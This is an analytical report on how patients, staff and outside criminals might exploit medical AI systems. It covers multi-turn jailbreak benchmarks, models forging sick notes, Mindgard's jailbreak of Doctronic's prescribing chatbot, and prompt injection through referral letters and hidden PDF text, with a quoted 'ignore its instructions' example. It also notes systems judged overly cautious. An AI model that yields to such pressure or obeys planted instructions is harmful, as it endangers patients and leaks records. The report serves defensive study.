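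Logs show how often patients push against a chatbot's limits, but not what happens when they keep pushing. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested this with 466 questions that a patient might ask, covering harmful medical advice, diagnosis, practising medicine without a licence, misinformation and discrimination. Each question began a conversation in which a simulated patient sent four messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

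Sheoran and Hao applied pressure in three ways. The first was a fixed script that appealed to urgency, then to authority and then to emotion. In the second, a model kept that order but reworded each message to suit the previous answer. In the third, the live attack, GPT-4o-mini read the whole conversation and chose its own tactics.

| Model tested | Attack | Unsafe at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
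|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed script | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded script | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live attack | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live attack | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The two models were almost equally safe on the first question, but by the fourth turn GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 19 times as often as the other model. A hospital that tested them only with single questions would have found little difference in safety.

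The 78.8% includes many answers that were only partly unsafe. At the fourth turn, 38 of GPT-4.1-mini's 466 answers (8%) were full violations. The first-turn figures also include questions that are hardly attacks, such as a patient asking what could explain blurred vision and a headache. That example comes from the diagnosis category, where 69.7% of first answers were already unsafe. Pressure raised the rate of unsafe answers much more for harmful advice, from 6.1% to 61.6%, and for misinformation, from 15.0% to 83.8%.

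Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to treat persistence as a warning sign. It openly described the user's messages as manipulation in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth answers. This is useful against an attacker, but the experiment included no honest patients who kept explaining themselves, so it can't show whether the model would become suspicious of them too.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score also depended on which model wrote the attacks. When Sheoran and Hao had Claude write them, 49.4% of its second answers were unsafe, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. They could not use the later turns because the attacking model increasingly refused to write the messages and the software passed its refusals on as if the patient had sent them.

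All three models are now superseded, so the percentages are weak evidence about a chatbot a hospital would install today. The models also ran without the instructions a hospital would normally add, which Sheoran and Hao expect would make them safer. But safety also declined over several turns in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, where the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. Models specialised for medicine did worse, falling below 4.0, so a hospital should not assume that a medical model is safer.

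The live attacker differs from most patients. It had instructions to obtain harmful information, a list of tactics, and no illness to worry about. It also kept going for all four turns, while 82% of the conversations in Paruchuri and colleagues' logs ended earlier. The 78.8% is therefore an estimate of what a determined person could have got from that model, but a poor estimate of how often patients would receive unsafe answers.

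About half of the attacker's second messages merely restated the request, which a frightened patient could do without knowing what a jailbreak is. GPT-4.1-mini still gave unsafe answers to such messages.

### Classifiers as a defence

Sheoran and Hao also tried putting a classifier in front of the chatbot. The classifier, itself a language model, labels each message as harmless or as one of the five risk categories. If it detects a risk, the software adds a note with the category and instructions for how the chatbot should respond.

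With GPT-4.1-mini as both classifier and chatbot, the note reduced unsafe answers at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%. At the second turn, 46.1% of answers were still unsafe with the note. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 48.5% over the conversation, but most of its errors confused one risk with another, and a note warning about the wrong risk still made the chatbot more careful.

False alarms were a larger problem. On single messages, the GPT classifier missed 5.4% of harmful questions but flagged 45% of harmless ones. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet missed 0.86% and flagged 16%. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 messages from patients are harmful:

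| Classifier | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19 of 20 | 441 of 980 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20 of 20 | 157 of 980 | 11% |

Even with the better classifier, about eight of every nine flagged messages would be harmless, so a hospital could not reasonably treat a flag as evidence against a patient.

The real false alarm rate might be lower, because the harmless questions came from a collection designed to resemble dangerous ones. A false alarm also doesn't block the patient, since the note only changes what the chatbot reads before it answers. Sheoran and Hao did not report how the note affected answers to harmless questions, which a hospital would need to know before using it.

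### Altered medical notes

*The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (Yadav and Yadav, 2026) tested whether commercial models would help a patient deceive an employer or a university with a false sick note. The researchers, at Pennsylvania State University, collected ten templates of doctors' notes from the web, none with real patients' details. They asked three models to change a name, a doctor, a date or a diagnosis. Each template had three or four details to change, and the researchers used several wordings, formats and replacement details, making 2,100 requests to each model and 6,300 in total.

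The requests were simple, and small changes in wording made little difference to refusals. The format of the note mattered much more for Claude:

| Format of the note | Refused by GPT-image-1.5 | Refused by Gemini 2.5 | Refused by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PDF | 6.7% | 0% | 91.1% |
| Text in the prompt | 3.1% | 0% | 7.0% |
| All formats | 3.3% | 0% | 66.0% |

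Yadav and Yadav regard Claude's low refusal rate for text as a serious weakness. Claude's behavior is inconsistent, but a model that replaces a name in plain text does little that the user could not do in a word processor. Editing an image without leaving traces takes more skill, so refusals matter most for images. GPT-image-1.5 refused none of the image requests and made the correct change in 94.7% of them, although it also altered something else in about a third. Gemini 2.5 made the correct change in only 36.6%. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

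Yadav and Yadav tested whether the results were convincing by asking 123 people to imagine that they were teaching assistants checking students' notes. They kept the 116 who passed an attention check. Each judged three original templates and three altered ones, and they accepted 64% of the altered notes.

The raters' overall accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The published figures imply that they accepted only about 56% of the unaltered notes, possibly because some templates contained placeholder names such as John Doe, which the models had replaced with more believable ones. Yadav and Yadav used only altered images with the correct change and no other visible edits, so the 64% does not mean that an employer would accept two-thirds of all AI-altered notes. The raters also could not telephone the clinic, a check that would expose even a good forgery.

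The experiment used public tools, so a forger doesn't need the hospital's model. Using it would be riskier, because the request would be stored under the patient's own name. The hospital's model would matter if it could issue notes itself. A patient could then get a genuine note by inventing a back injury, and the clinic would confirm it to any employer who called.

### Exaggerating symptoms to a triage bot

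Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A triage bot relies on what patients report, so a patient who wants an earlier appointment can report worse symptoms than they have.

Patients already try to get past limits set by people. Atherton, Eccles and colleagues (2025), in *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change*, interviewed 74 patients and 70 staff at eight English GP practices. Some practices limited advance booking because patients often missed appointments made far ahead. These limits increased demand for urgent appointments, and some patients (the number is not reported) described exaggerating their symptoms to get one.

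Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 senior doctors in South Africa for *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*. One doctor described patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair, apparently unable to talk, then moved to an ordinary chair as soon as a nurse had assessed them. The doctors did not think such patients were simply greedy for attention. Some had waited weeks for a clinic appointment, and some would lose a day's pay if they brought their employer a clinic attendance note.

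Patients who pretend to be sicker than they are can harm others by making them wait longer for urgent care. At one of the hospitals, patients in the second most urgent group, which includes people who may be having a heart attack, waited two to four hours on average, although the target was ten minutes.

By the easier-route test, a bot makes lying easier because the patient no longer has to act ill. The Swedish nurses said that they listened to a patient's breathing, coughing and tone of voice on the telephone, and that they lost these cues with written triage. But a bot may also make lying less necessary, because it may recommend more care than the patient needs anyway. Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, quote a GP whose practice used an "overly cautious" system that flagged minor complaints as needing an appointment. More recently,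 Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in only 35.2% of non-urgent cases, often suggesting unnecessary care.

In the same test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergencies. A patient who insists that something is seriously wrong may therefore be correcting the bot's mistake. Human triage can fail in the same way. One of the South African doctors recalled a young patient with abdominal cramps whom staff had classed as non-urgent. The patient gave up waiting, went to a GP and was dead on arrival when brought back that day.

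A patient who overstates a symptom is an adversary only if they do it knowingly. The Swedish nurses said that people with a blocked nose routinely tick "breathing difficulties" on the form. Those patients are answering honestly, even if a nurse means something else by the phrase. A patient who rates their pain as nine out of ten is not an adversary either, because nobody else can say what the right number is. But a patient who falsely reports chest pain to be seen before others is knowingly getting around the rule that the sickest go first. Even if they have waited six weeks and are badly worried, they are an adversary, just like a clinician who enters a false reason to get past a restriction.

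A chatbot can rarely tell a patient who invents symptoms from an honest one. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that health agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies, so a patient who convincingly faked one would probably get most of them to escalate. The better agents asked two or three specific questions before recommending a level of care. Inconsistent answers might reveal an invented symptom, but honest patients also give them, and sometimes understate what is wrong. The Independent's *GPs raise alarm as patients flag life-threatening symptoms via non-urgent form* (2025) reports that patients in England had used forms meant for routine requests to report severe vomiting and difficulty breathing.

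Teaching a bot to discount patients' reports would be dangerous because it could also discount honest ones. Suppose 1,000 people report a severe symptom and 50 of them are exaggerating. A bot that flagged half of the exaggerators and 4% of the honest patients would move 25 people down the queue correctly and 38 wrongly. It is safer for the bot to accept the report and for a clinician to check it at the next step, which wastes some time when the patient has lied. Practices could also reduce the motive to lie by letting patients book ordinary appointments further ahead, though more patients might then miss them.

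## People seeking controlled drugs

Inventing chest pain may get a patient an earlier appointment from a triage bot, while inventing back pain may get them oxycodone from a doctor. Oxycodone is an opioid painkiller that can cause addiction and is sold illegally. It is a controlled drug, which means the law restricts its supply because of the risk of misuse. American law sorts controlled drugs into schedules and puts oxycodone, the active ingredient of OxyContin, in Schedule II, the strictest group that doctors may ordinarily prescribe.

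Some patients deceive a prescriber to get a prescription for controlled drugs. Controlled drugs are also diverted by some staff, who take them from medical supply for personal use or sale. A nurse or anaesthetist can often reach the drug without a prescription, but needs a record that explains where it went.

### Patients who deceive prescribers

The usual deceptions are simple. A patient may exaggerate pain, falsely claim to have lost a prescription, use another person's name, or hide that another doctor already prescribes the same drug. Getting overlapping prescriptions from several doctors is called doctor shopping.

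Nobody can reliably count the patients who lie to get controlled drugs, because no test can measure pain and a successful lie leaves a chart that looks like ordinary treatment. Doctor shopping, which means getting prescriptions for the same drug from several doctors, is easier to detect. In almost every American state, pharmacies report each controlled drug they dispense to a prescription-monitoring database, along with the patient, the quantity and the prescriber. A doctor who looks up a new patient can see, for example, that two other doctors prescribed the patient oxycodone that month.

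The database cannot reveal a patient who lies to only one doctor. It can also make an honest patient look suspicious. Someone who has a tooth removed, breaks a wrist and then moves to another town could easily have opioid prescriptions from three prescribers in six months. If the next doctor refuses treatment because of that record, the patient may be left in pain or turn to illegal pills.

American household surveys have long found that people who misuse prescription painkillers mostly get them from a friend, a relative or one doctor, and rarely from several doctors. Someone who can get leftover tablets from a relative has an easier route than deceiving a chatbot, and so has little reason to try. The medical route still has a large advantage over buying illegal pills, because those may contain fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, while a pharmacy's tablets contain what the label lists. Some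 people would therefore put real effort into deceiving a prescription service if it seemed likely to work.

### Staff who divert drugs

Diversion in a hospital usually happens close to the patient. An employee may record a dose that the patient never received, take out more than the order requires, or keep what is left in a vial. The patient may get too little pain relief or none. In several American outbreaks, employees who injected themselves from patients' syringes infected patients with hepatitis C.

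Hospitals keep many controlled drugs in automated dispensing cabinets, which record who took out which drug and for which patient. Investigators compare these records with the doses in patients' charts, and compare each employee's withdrawals with those of colleagues who do similar work. The work has to be similar because a nurse who cares for patients just after surgery will legitimately take out more opioids than one in a skin clinic.

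As with snooping, known cases are a poor guide to how common diversion is. Estimates of drug and alcohol misuse among health workers are also a poor guide, because many workers who misuse drugs or alcohol never take anything from their employer.

A language model is less useful to someone stealing drugs than to someone snooping through patient records, because it cannot open a drug cabinet. A nurse could still ask a note-drafting assistant for an entry about severe pain to justify a dose that the patient never received. But the nurse could write that entry without help, and the saved request might later become evidence.

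An agent with permission to change records would be more useful to an employee stealing drugs. Advocate Health already runs autonomous agents for inpatient pharmacy. If a hospital let such an agent explain or close differences between the cabinet's count and the charts, an employee who misled it could remove the discrepancy that investigators look for. There is no public evidence that Advocate's agents can do this, but a hospital should check whether an agent can before connecting it to its drug records.

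### From a request to a bottle of tablets

If a patient asks a telehealth service for oxycodone and a model conducts the first interview, the request still has to pass through several steps before the patient gets any tablets. The order of these steps varies because many states require the prescriber to check the prescription monitoring database before signing.

| Step | What happens | Would persuading the model help the patient? |
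|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model records the patient's history and drafts a note or an order | Yes, because the draft is what the prescriber reads |
| Prescriber review | A doctor decides whether the drug and dose are suitable | Only if the doctor relies on the draft |
| Two-factor signing | The doctor proves their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code from a separate device | No, because the model has neither |
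| Monitoring-database check | The doctor looks up the patient's earlier controlled drugs | No, if the doctor reads the record directly |
| Pharmacist | The pharmacist checks the prescription and may call the doctor or refuse to fill it | No, though a convincing explanation from the doctor's office could help |

The signing step enforces a legal limit. Under the federal rule, which the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services quotes in a settlement with a clinician, only an individual practitioner authorised by the state may issue a prescription for a controlled drug. That authority can be limited to certain drugs; this clinician's permission for Schedule II covered only those containing hydrocodone. Office staff may prepare a controlled-drug prescription for a doctor to sign, and a model that drafts one is in roughly the same position.

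Two-factor signing is effective against a person who has stolen a doctor's password but not the second device. It doesn't help when the doctor signs without reading, because it verifies only who signed.

The database check and the pharmacist are valuable because their information does not come from the conversation. A service can lose that advantage if it has a model read the monitoring record and give the doctor a one-line summary, because a patient who has misled the model may influence the summary too. Showing the doctor the record itself would avoid the problem and take perhaps a minute per patient.

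### The Utah pilot

The best-documented use of a model in this chain is in Utah, although the pilot there does not cover controlled drugs. The state's AI office can temporarily waive professional rules to let a company test a product. According to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026.

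A patient goes to a dedicated website and confirms their identity. As a check, the patient photographs the label of an earlier prescription (Drug Topics, *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions*, 2026). The system also looks for the prescription in a national pharmacy database, and the chatbot asks about the patient's health (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). If the chatbot finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor.

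The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excluded controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The system cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

The pharmacy database is a better check on a dishonest patient than the photograph. A patient can alter a picture of a label, much as researchers had models alter doctors' notes, but would find it far harder to alter a pharmacy's report of what it dispensed. The AI office acknowledges, however, that a full chart may contain a doctor's suspicion of diversion, which a list of dispensed drugs does not.

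In May 2026 the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their charts or book a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline if they gave a reason. The office wanted to avoid excluding people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate it cites. A patient whose chart mentioned suspected diversion would presumably decline. The original prescriber might not notice the renewal, because Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert them. Doctronic does send the renewal to Surescripts, the network that supplies the pharmacy records, where a doctor's EHR can find it. These gaps matter little for a blood pressure tablet but would be serious if the list ever included opioids.

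### Mindgard's test of the public chatbot

In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that they got it to spread false claims about vaccines, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and triple a dose of OxyContin. Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, so it gains from publicity about such weaknesses.

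SC Media reports that the chatbot also put the tripled dose in a SOAP note meant for a doctor. A SOAP note is a standard record of a patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. Most effects of the manipulation ended with the conversation, but a note can remain afterward and reach a clinician who never saw how the patient got the chatbot to write it.

Mindgard told Doctronic about the flaws on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January saying that the company had resolved the issue. Mindgard replied on 27 January that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic closed the request again on 29 January. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that such systems were among the easiest he had ever broken.

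Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the pilot's. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that the pilot's software identifies the drug from the patient's records and checks the dose against outside databases. Pavelle argues that a researcher might get the chatbot to promise another drug but could not make the rest of the software prescribe it. He also told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled drugs from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or a note.

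This is a good answer to the claim that Mindgard could have obtained OxyContin, but it doesn't show how well the pilot's own software would withstand an attack. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article, calls the difference between the systems reassuring but not conclusive.

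The state had more access than Mindgard. In a status update on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. It also judged that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". Someone trying to obtain drugs by deception is not a typical user, so the relevant assurance for this adversary is the one about hard stops.

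### The medical board's objection and what followed

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board wrote to the AI office and strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme at once (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient might stay on an unsuitable drug for years. The letter does not mention drug seekers or Mindgard's test.

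The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. This review was the first of three phases. In the second, a clinician reviews each prescription soon after the system issues it. In the third, clinicians check a random sample, which The Next Web puts at 5% to 10%.

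The state nevertheless changed the pilot over the following months. In a May memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before renewals of certain blood thinners. It also proposed deleting a term of service that exempted Doctronic from malpractice liability. The AI office set up a joint working group with the board and started an independent evaluation.

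Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. It gives these results for the first five months, all from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests the system recommended for renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first physician approved | 91% |
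| Recommended renewals that the first or second physician considered appropriate | 97% |
| Requests the system passed to a physician instead | 28% |
| Of those, cases in which physicians considered the system too cautious | 31% |

The sample was small, and the results measure agreement about patients who were presumably honest. They do not show how often the system or its reviewers would detect a lie. The company's earlier study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which its diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time, does not show this either.

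Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to leave the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now needs 250 for each group of medicines, and the office must still approve the move. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the office could extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time.

The programme has grown. In March the state approved a second renewal service, from Legion Health, but the Utah Department of Commerce barred it from prescribing controlled drugs, benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) and antipsychotics. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots in October that could eventually work without human review. Two go beyond renewals, one involving care plans for pelvic floor therapy and the other first prescriptions for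 acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The AI office limits the acne system to creams and gels, and in its first stage two physicians must approve every prescription.

A service that renews prescriptions can compare a request with an earlier prescription from a human clinician. When a service starts treatment, it lacks this protection and has to rely more on what the patient reports. Patients have little to gain by lying to get an acne cream, but they can have more to gain with a painkiller or a sedative, and their own account would be most of the evidence.

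### What a drug seeker would still need

Mindgard obtained a sentence and a note, but a person who wanted to take or sell OxyContin would also have needed a doctor willing to sign, a way past Doctronic's ban on controlled drugs, and a pharmacist willing to fill the prescription. In the Utah pilot, the drug would also have had to be on the fixed list. Schedule II drugs are a poor fit for any refill service because federal law requires a new prescription for each fill.

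The tripled dose is therefore weak evidence that drug seekers could use the pilot. It is better evidence that a doctor should not trust a note merely because the company's own chatbot wrote it. A public chatbot that recommends methamphetamine also endangers anyone who follows its advice, whether or not it can prescribe.

Pavelle made a similar argument about motive to MedCity News. He said people might try to get improper doses of drugs on the list, but added, "I don't know that there's a large black market for statins", which lower cholesterol. Drug seekers probably have little interest in most of the list.

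Butalbital was different from the other drugs on the original list. It is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, and doctors prescribe it in combination tablets for headaches. It is a controlled substance, but the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Table of Exempted Prescription Products* (2025) lists many tablets and capsules that combine it with a common painkiller and caffeine. These products are exempt from some of the rules for controlled drugs. In May 2026, the agency's *Schedules of Controlled Substances; Removal of Exemption Status for Inactive Butalbital Products* (2026) proposed ending the exemption for some of them.

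The exemption probably explains how butalbital got onto a list that was supposed to exclude controlled drugs. Utah had promised on its page about the pilot that the system would not handle "controlled or addictive substances". The AI office later removed butalbital but gives no reason in its answers to the public. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the pilot to get butalbital.

A person dependent on butalbital who already had a prescription could have requested a renewal and denied having any problems, without having to persuade the model to do anything improper. Testing a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks would miss this weakness. A fixed list is a strong safeguard against persuasion, but only for the drugs that someone remembered to leave off it.

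### A tired reviewer

The argument that a chat is not a prescription depends on the doctor who reads the note. Suppose a telehealth service does prescribe opioids, and a doctor reaches the last 20 of the day's 150 drafts. One is a neat note about a patient with long-standing pain who takes 30 milligrams of OxyContin every 12 hours. Mindgard's researchers raised the chatbot's standard dose to this level, which is three times the usual level for most adults. The dose would not look absurd, because OxyContin comes in 30-milligram tablets and some patients who have taken opioids for years properly take that much. The doctor signs and passes the two-factor check, which confirms who is signing but not whether the dose is right.

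A clinician's review may not catch a patient's false claims. Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts, and Utah's AI office describes ordinary clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests, giving each one limited review. A note from the service's own software may also look more reliable than the same claims from a patient on a video call. As with a triage bot, the patient no longer has to act out the symptoms.

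The Utah figures are somewhat reassuring because reviewers did not approve everything. They asked for more information in about 9% of the cases the system would have renewed. In most of those cases, though, a second physician thought the request was unnecessary. Reviewers may make fewer requests if most are judged unnecessary, especially once the system is no longer new and the state watches less closely.

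A careful reviewer offers less protection if a person can keep trying. If reviewers catch 90% of false notes and each attempt is independent, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Identity checks reduce this risk by stopping one person from appearing as ten patients. A service could measure its reviewers' catch rate by occasionally adding invented cases to the queue and cancelling any that a reviewer approves.

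After a clinician signs the prescription, the remaining checks are the monitoring database and the pharmacist. If the patient received 10 milligrams last month, a jump to 30 should stand out to anyone who compares the two doses. A patient with no earlier prescriptions who asks for an ordinary dose would be much harder to catch, because the database would contain nothing that contradicts the note.

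That patient could already try the same lie on a doctor in person. A model would make the lie easier if it turned a vague story into a professional note, and would lead to more attempts if the service let people try many times with little effort. To reduce the first risk, the note could mark each fact as coming from the patient or from a pharmacy or medical record. The tired doctor would then see at once that the current dose, the diagnosis and the years of treatment all came only from the patient.

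## Outside criminals and others who plant instructions

A person who lies to a telehealth service's model to get oxycodone has to use the service. Outsiders usually have no account at the hospital they want to exploit, but they may be able to send it a document that its model will read. They include ransomware groups, dealers in stolen data, and businesses that would never break into a network but might add an instruction for the model to a letter.

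### What outsiders want

Extortion is probably the goal that most threatens a hospital. The criminals lock its files so that staff cannot work, threaten to publish patients' records, or both. In the Change Healthcare attack, the attackers used a stolen password to enter through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity, and the company's owner paid a $22 million ransom. A clinical model would have helped them little, because locking files requires control of the servers, which an assistant that reads charts cannot provide, and a threat to publish works best with a copy of the whole database.

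In 2020, an extortionist who had stolen therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients. A language model could help such a person find the most embarrassing notes. But someone who already has the notes can use their own model, which leaves no log at the hospital.

Criminals who resell records want names, birth dates and insurance numbers for as many people as possible. A chart assistant is a slow way to collect these details. At one chart a minute, day and night, a thief would need 69 days to get through 100,000 charts, which would give the hospital time to notice.

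Billing fraud often means charging an insurer for care that nobody received. Criminals who do this need patients' insurance details and a business that can submit claims, and they have no use for a hospital's model. In June 2025, American prosecutors charged members of a group that had allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies and used the stolen identities of more than a million people. The group allegedly billed $10.6 billion to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, for urinary catheters and other equipment.

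A dishonest provider with real patients might have more use for planted instructions, because a clinician has to order each unnecessary scan. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave models real patients' notes together with malicious instructions. The share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a scan rose from 30% to 94% for MRI and from 43% to 94% for ultrasound. Other malicious instructions increased its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 1% to 61%. However, the attacker in this experiment wrote the model's instructions, which a scanning company normally cannot do at a hospital. The company could instead pay doctors for referrals, which is also illegal but much more familiar.

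Someone promoting a product has a clearer reason to target the model, because the model's answer is itself valuable to them. Older clinical software provides a precedent in Practice Fusion, an American EHR company that admitted taking payments from an opioid maker in return for alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle the investigations. The opioid maker could pay the vendor, so it did not need to hack anything. A supplement seller without such a partner might try planting text instead. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists the manipulation of preferences as one effect of injection, alongside leaks and unauthorised actions. Such manipulation could be hard to notice if the model merely favoured one of several reasonable products.

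### Impostors on record exchanges

Someone who wants records can also request them under false pretences. American hospitals share charts through national exchange networks, and their software often responds automatically when another organisation states that it is treating the patient. In January 2026, Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, which connects other businesses to these networks, and several other companies. They alleged that companies had obtained records for other purposes, such as finding clients for lawyers, by falsely claiming to treat the patients. Health Gorilla denied the allegations.

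If the allegations are true, this route is better for the impostor than attacking a clinical model on every part of the easier-route test. It is easier because the impostor, like the nurse who looks up a colleague, needs only a false reason to get a response from the hospital's software and doesn't have to deceive a model. It is safer because each request looks like one from a real clinic, and it works on a larger scale because a company can send requests all day.

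Exchanges carry documents into hospitals as well as out, so a dishonest participant in a network like the one that supplies Saint-Luc's assistant could send a document with instructions planted in it. The suit against Health Gorilla concerns how companies obtained records, not planted instructions.

### When the model is the easier route

A criminal has a good reason to attack a hospital through a language model if the model is part of an agent that can open many charts, read text from outsiders and send information out of the hospital.

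Suppose a hospital uses an agent to process referrals from other clinics. The agent reads each letter, looks up the patient, checks the chart for missing tests and replies to the clinic. A referral could concern any patient, so the hospital lets the agent's account open every chart. A criminal then sends a fake referral that includes a request for other patients' information. If the model treats the request as an instruction, the agent looks up the information and puts it in the reply. The criminal needs no password or software flaw, and the log looks normal because the agent routinely opens charts and answers letters.

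The attack depends on all of these permissions. If the agent could open only the chart of the patient named in the letter, the criminal could get at most that chart. If it could reply only to clinics the hospital already knew, a stranger would receive nothing. An assistant limited to the selected patient, like the one at Saint-Luc, is therefore a poor target. Goh and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a poorly secured model to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. Even a model that followed this order could not produce the list if the software around it could open only one chart.

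According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), outsiders can plant instructions without access to the conversation between the user and the agent. They only need a way to put content in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will read. The survey cites tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models with several tools. It also describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that let text in a project's files make the agent run commands.

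Those tests did not involve hospitals, and newer models may resist better. A criminal could still profit from a low success rate, because letters cost little to send. If each letter had a 1% chance of working and the attempts were independent, sending 300 would give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But success in a test may mean only that the model began to follow the planted text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* describes WASP, a set of tests that separates partial progress from completing the attacker's goal. The criminal with the referral would gain only if the model completed the goal.

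An AI agent has already leaked information from a hospital without any attacker. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the AI note-taker in the Ontario case, which emailed out a summary of a meeting, had joined through the personal calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. The note-taker could hear a private discussion and send email, which was enough to cause the leak. Brinsa notes that hospitals are now introducing agents that can schedule appointments and start requests for an insurer's approval, both of which involve sending information to someone else.

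### Referrals, portal messages and uploads

People who are not criminals may also plant text in clinical documents. A patient could add a line to a portal message to ask any software that reads it to mark the message as urgent. Someone applying for disability benefits could upload a report with a hidden instruction to make their condition appear severe in summaries. A private clinic could use its referral letters to recommend its own follow-up appointments.

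The person who delivers the text may also not know that it contains an instruction. For example, a supplement company could offer patients a free form to fill in and take to their doctor, and hide in the file an instruction to recommend its product. The patient would upload the form in good faith. A hospital that found the instruction should check where the file came from before treating the patient as the adversary.

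Text is fairly easy to hide in a PDF. A person sees the displayed page, but a model often receives only the words that other software has extracted from the file, so a doctor could read a referral carefully and never see a sentence that the assistant reads. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that extraction can discard the evidence that a passage was hidden, such as its position or the way the file displays it. A filter that examines only the extracted words may therefore miss a hidden sentence if its wording isn't suspicious.

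Anyone who can alter the hospital's data can also plant text. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that injection can result from ordinary data tampering, and that text in clinical language can influence treatment decisions or present made-up evidence. Some of this is not prompt injection as defined here. A false statement that a patient tolerates penicillin could mislead a doctor as easily as a model, and because it contains no instruction, teaching the model to ignore instructions in documents would not solve the problem.

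Academic publishing has a close precedent for planted text by people with something to gain. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* tested whether hidden instructions in a manuscript could get it a good review from a model. The study used one urology paper in four versions, three of which contained deliberate flaws. In 2025, journalists found similar instructions in real research papers, mostly in computer science, put there by researchers who wanted favourable reviews. A clinic that wants more patients is more like these researchers than like a ransomware group, because it has a modest interest in the model's answer, already sends documents that the model reads, and might not think of an extra line as an attack.

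### Unsafe advice in simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025) reports the experiment with the highest success rates, which simulated patients asking a chatbot for medical advice. In each of its 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular substance. In some it was red ginseng, a herbal supplement, for conditions such as diabetes or cancer. In others it was oxycodone for a cough or headache, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

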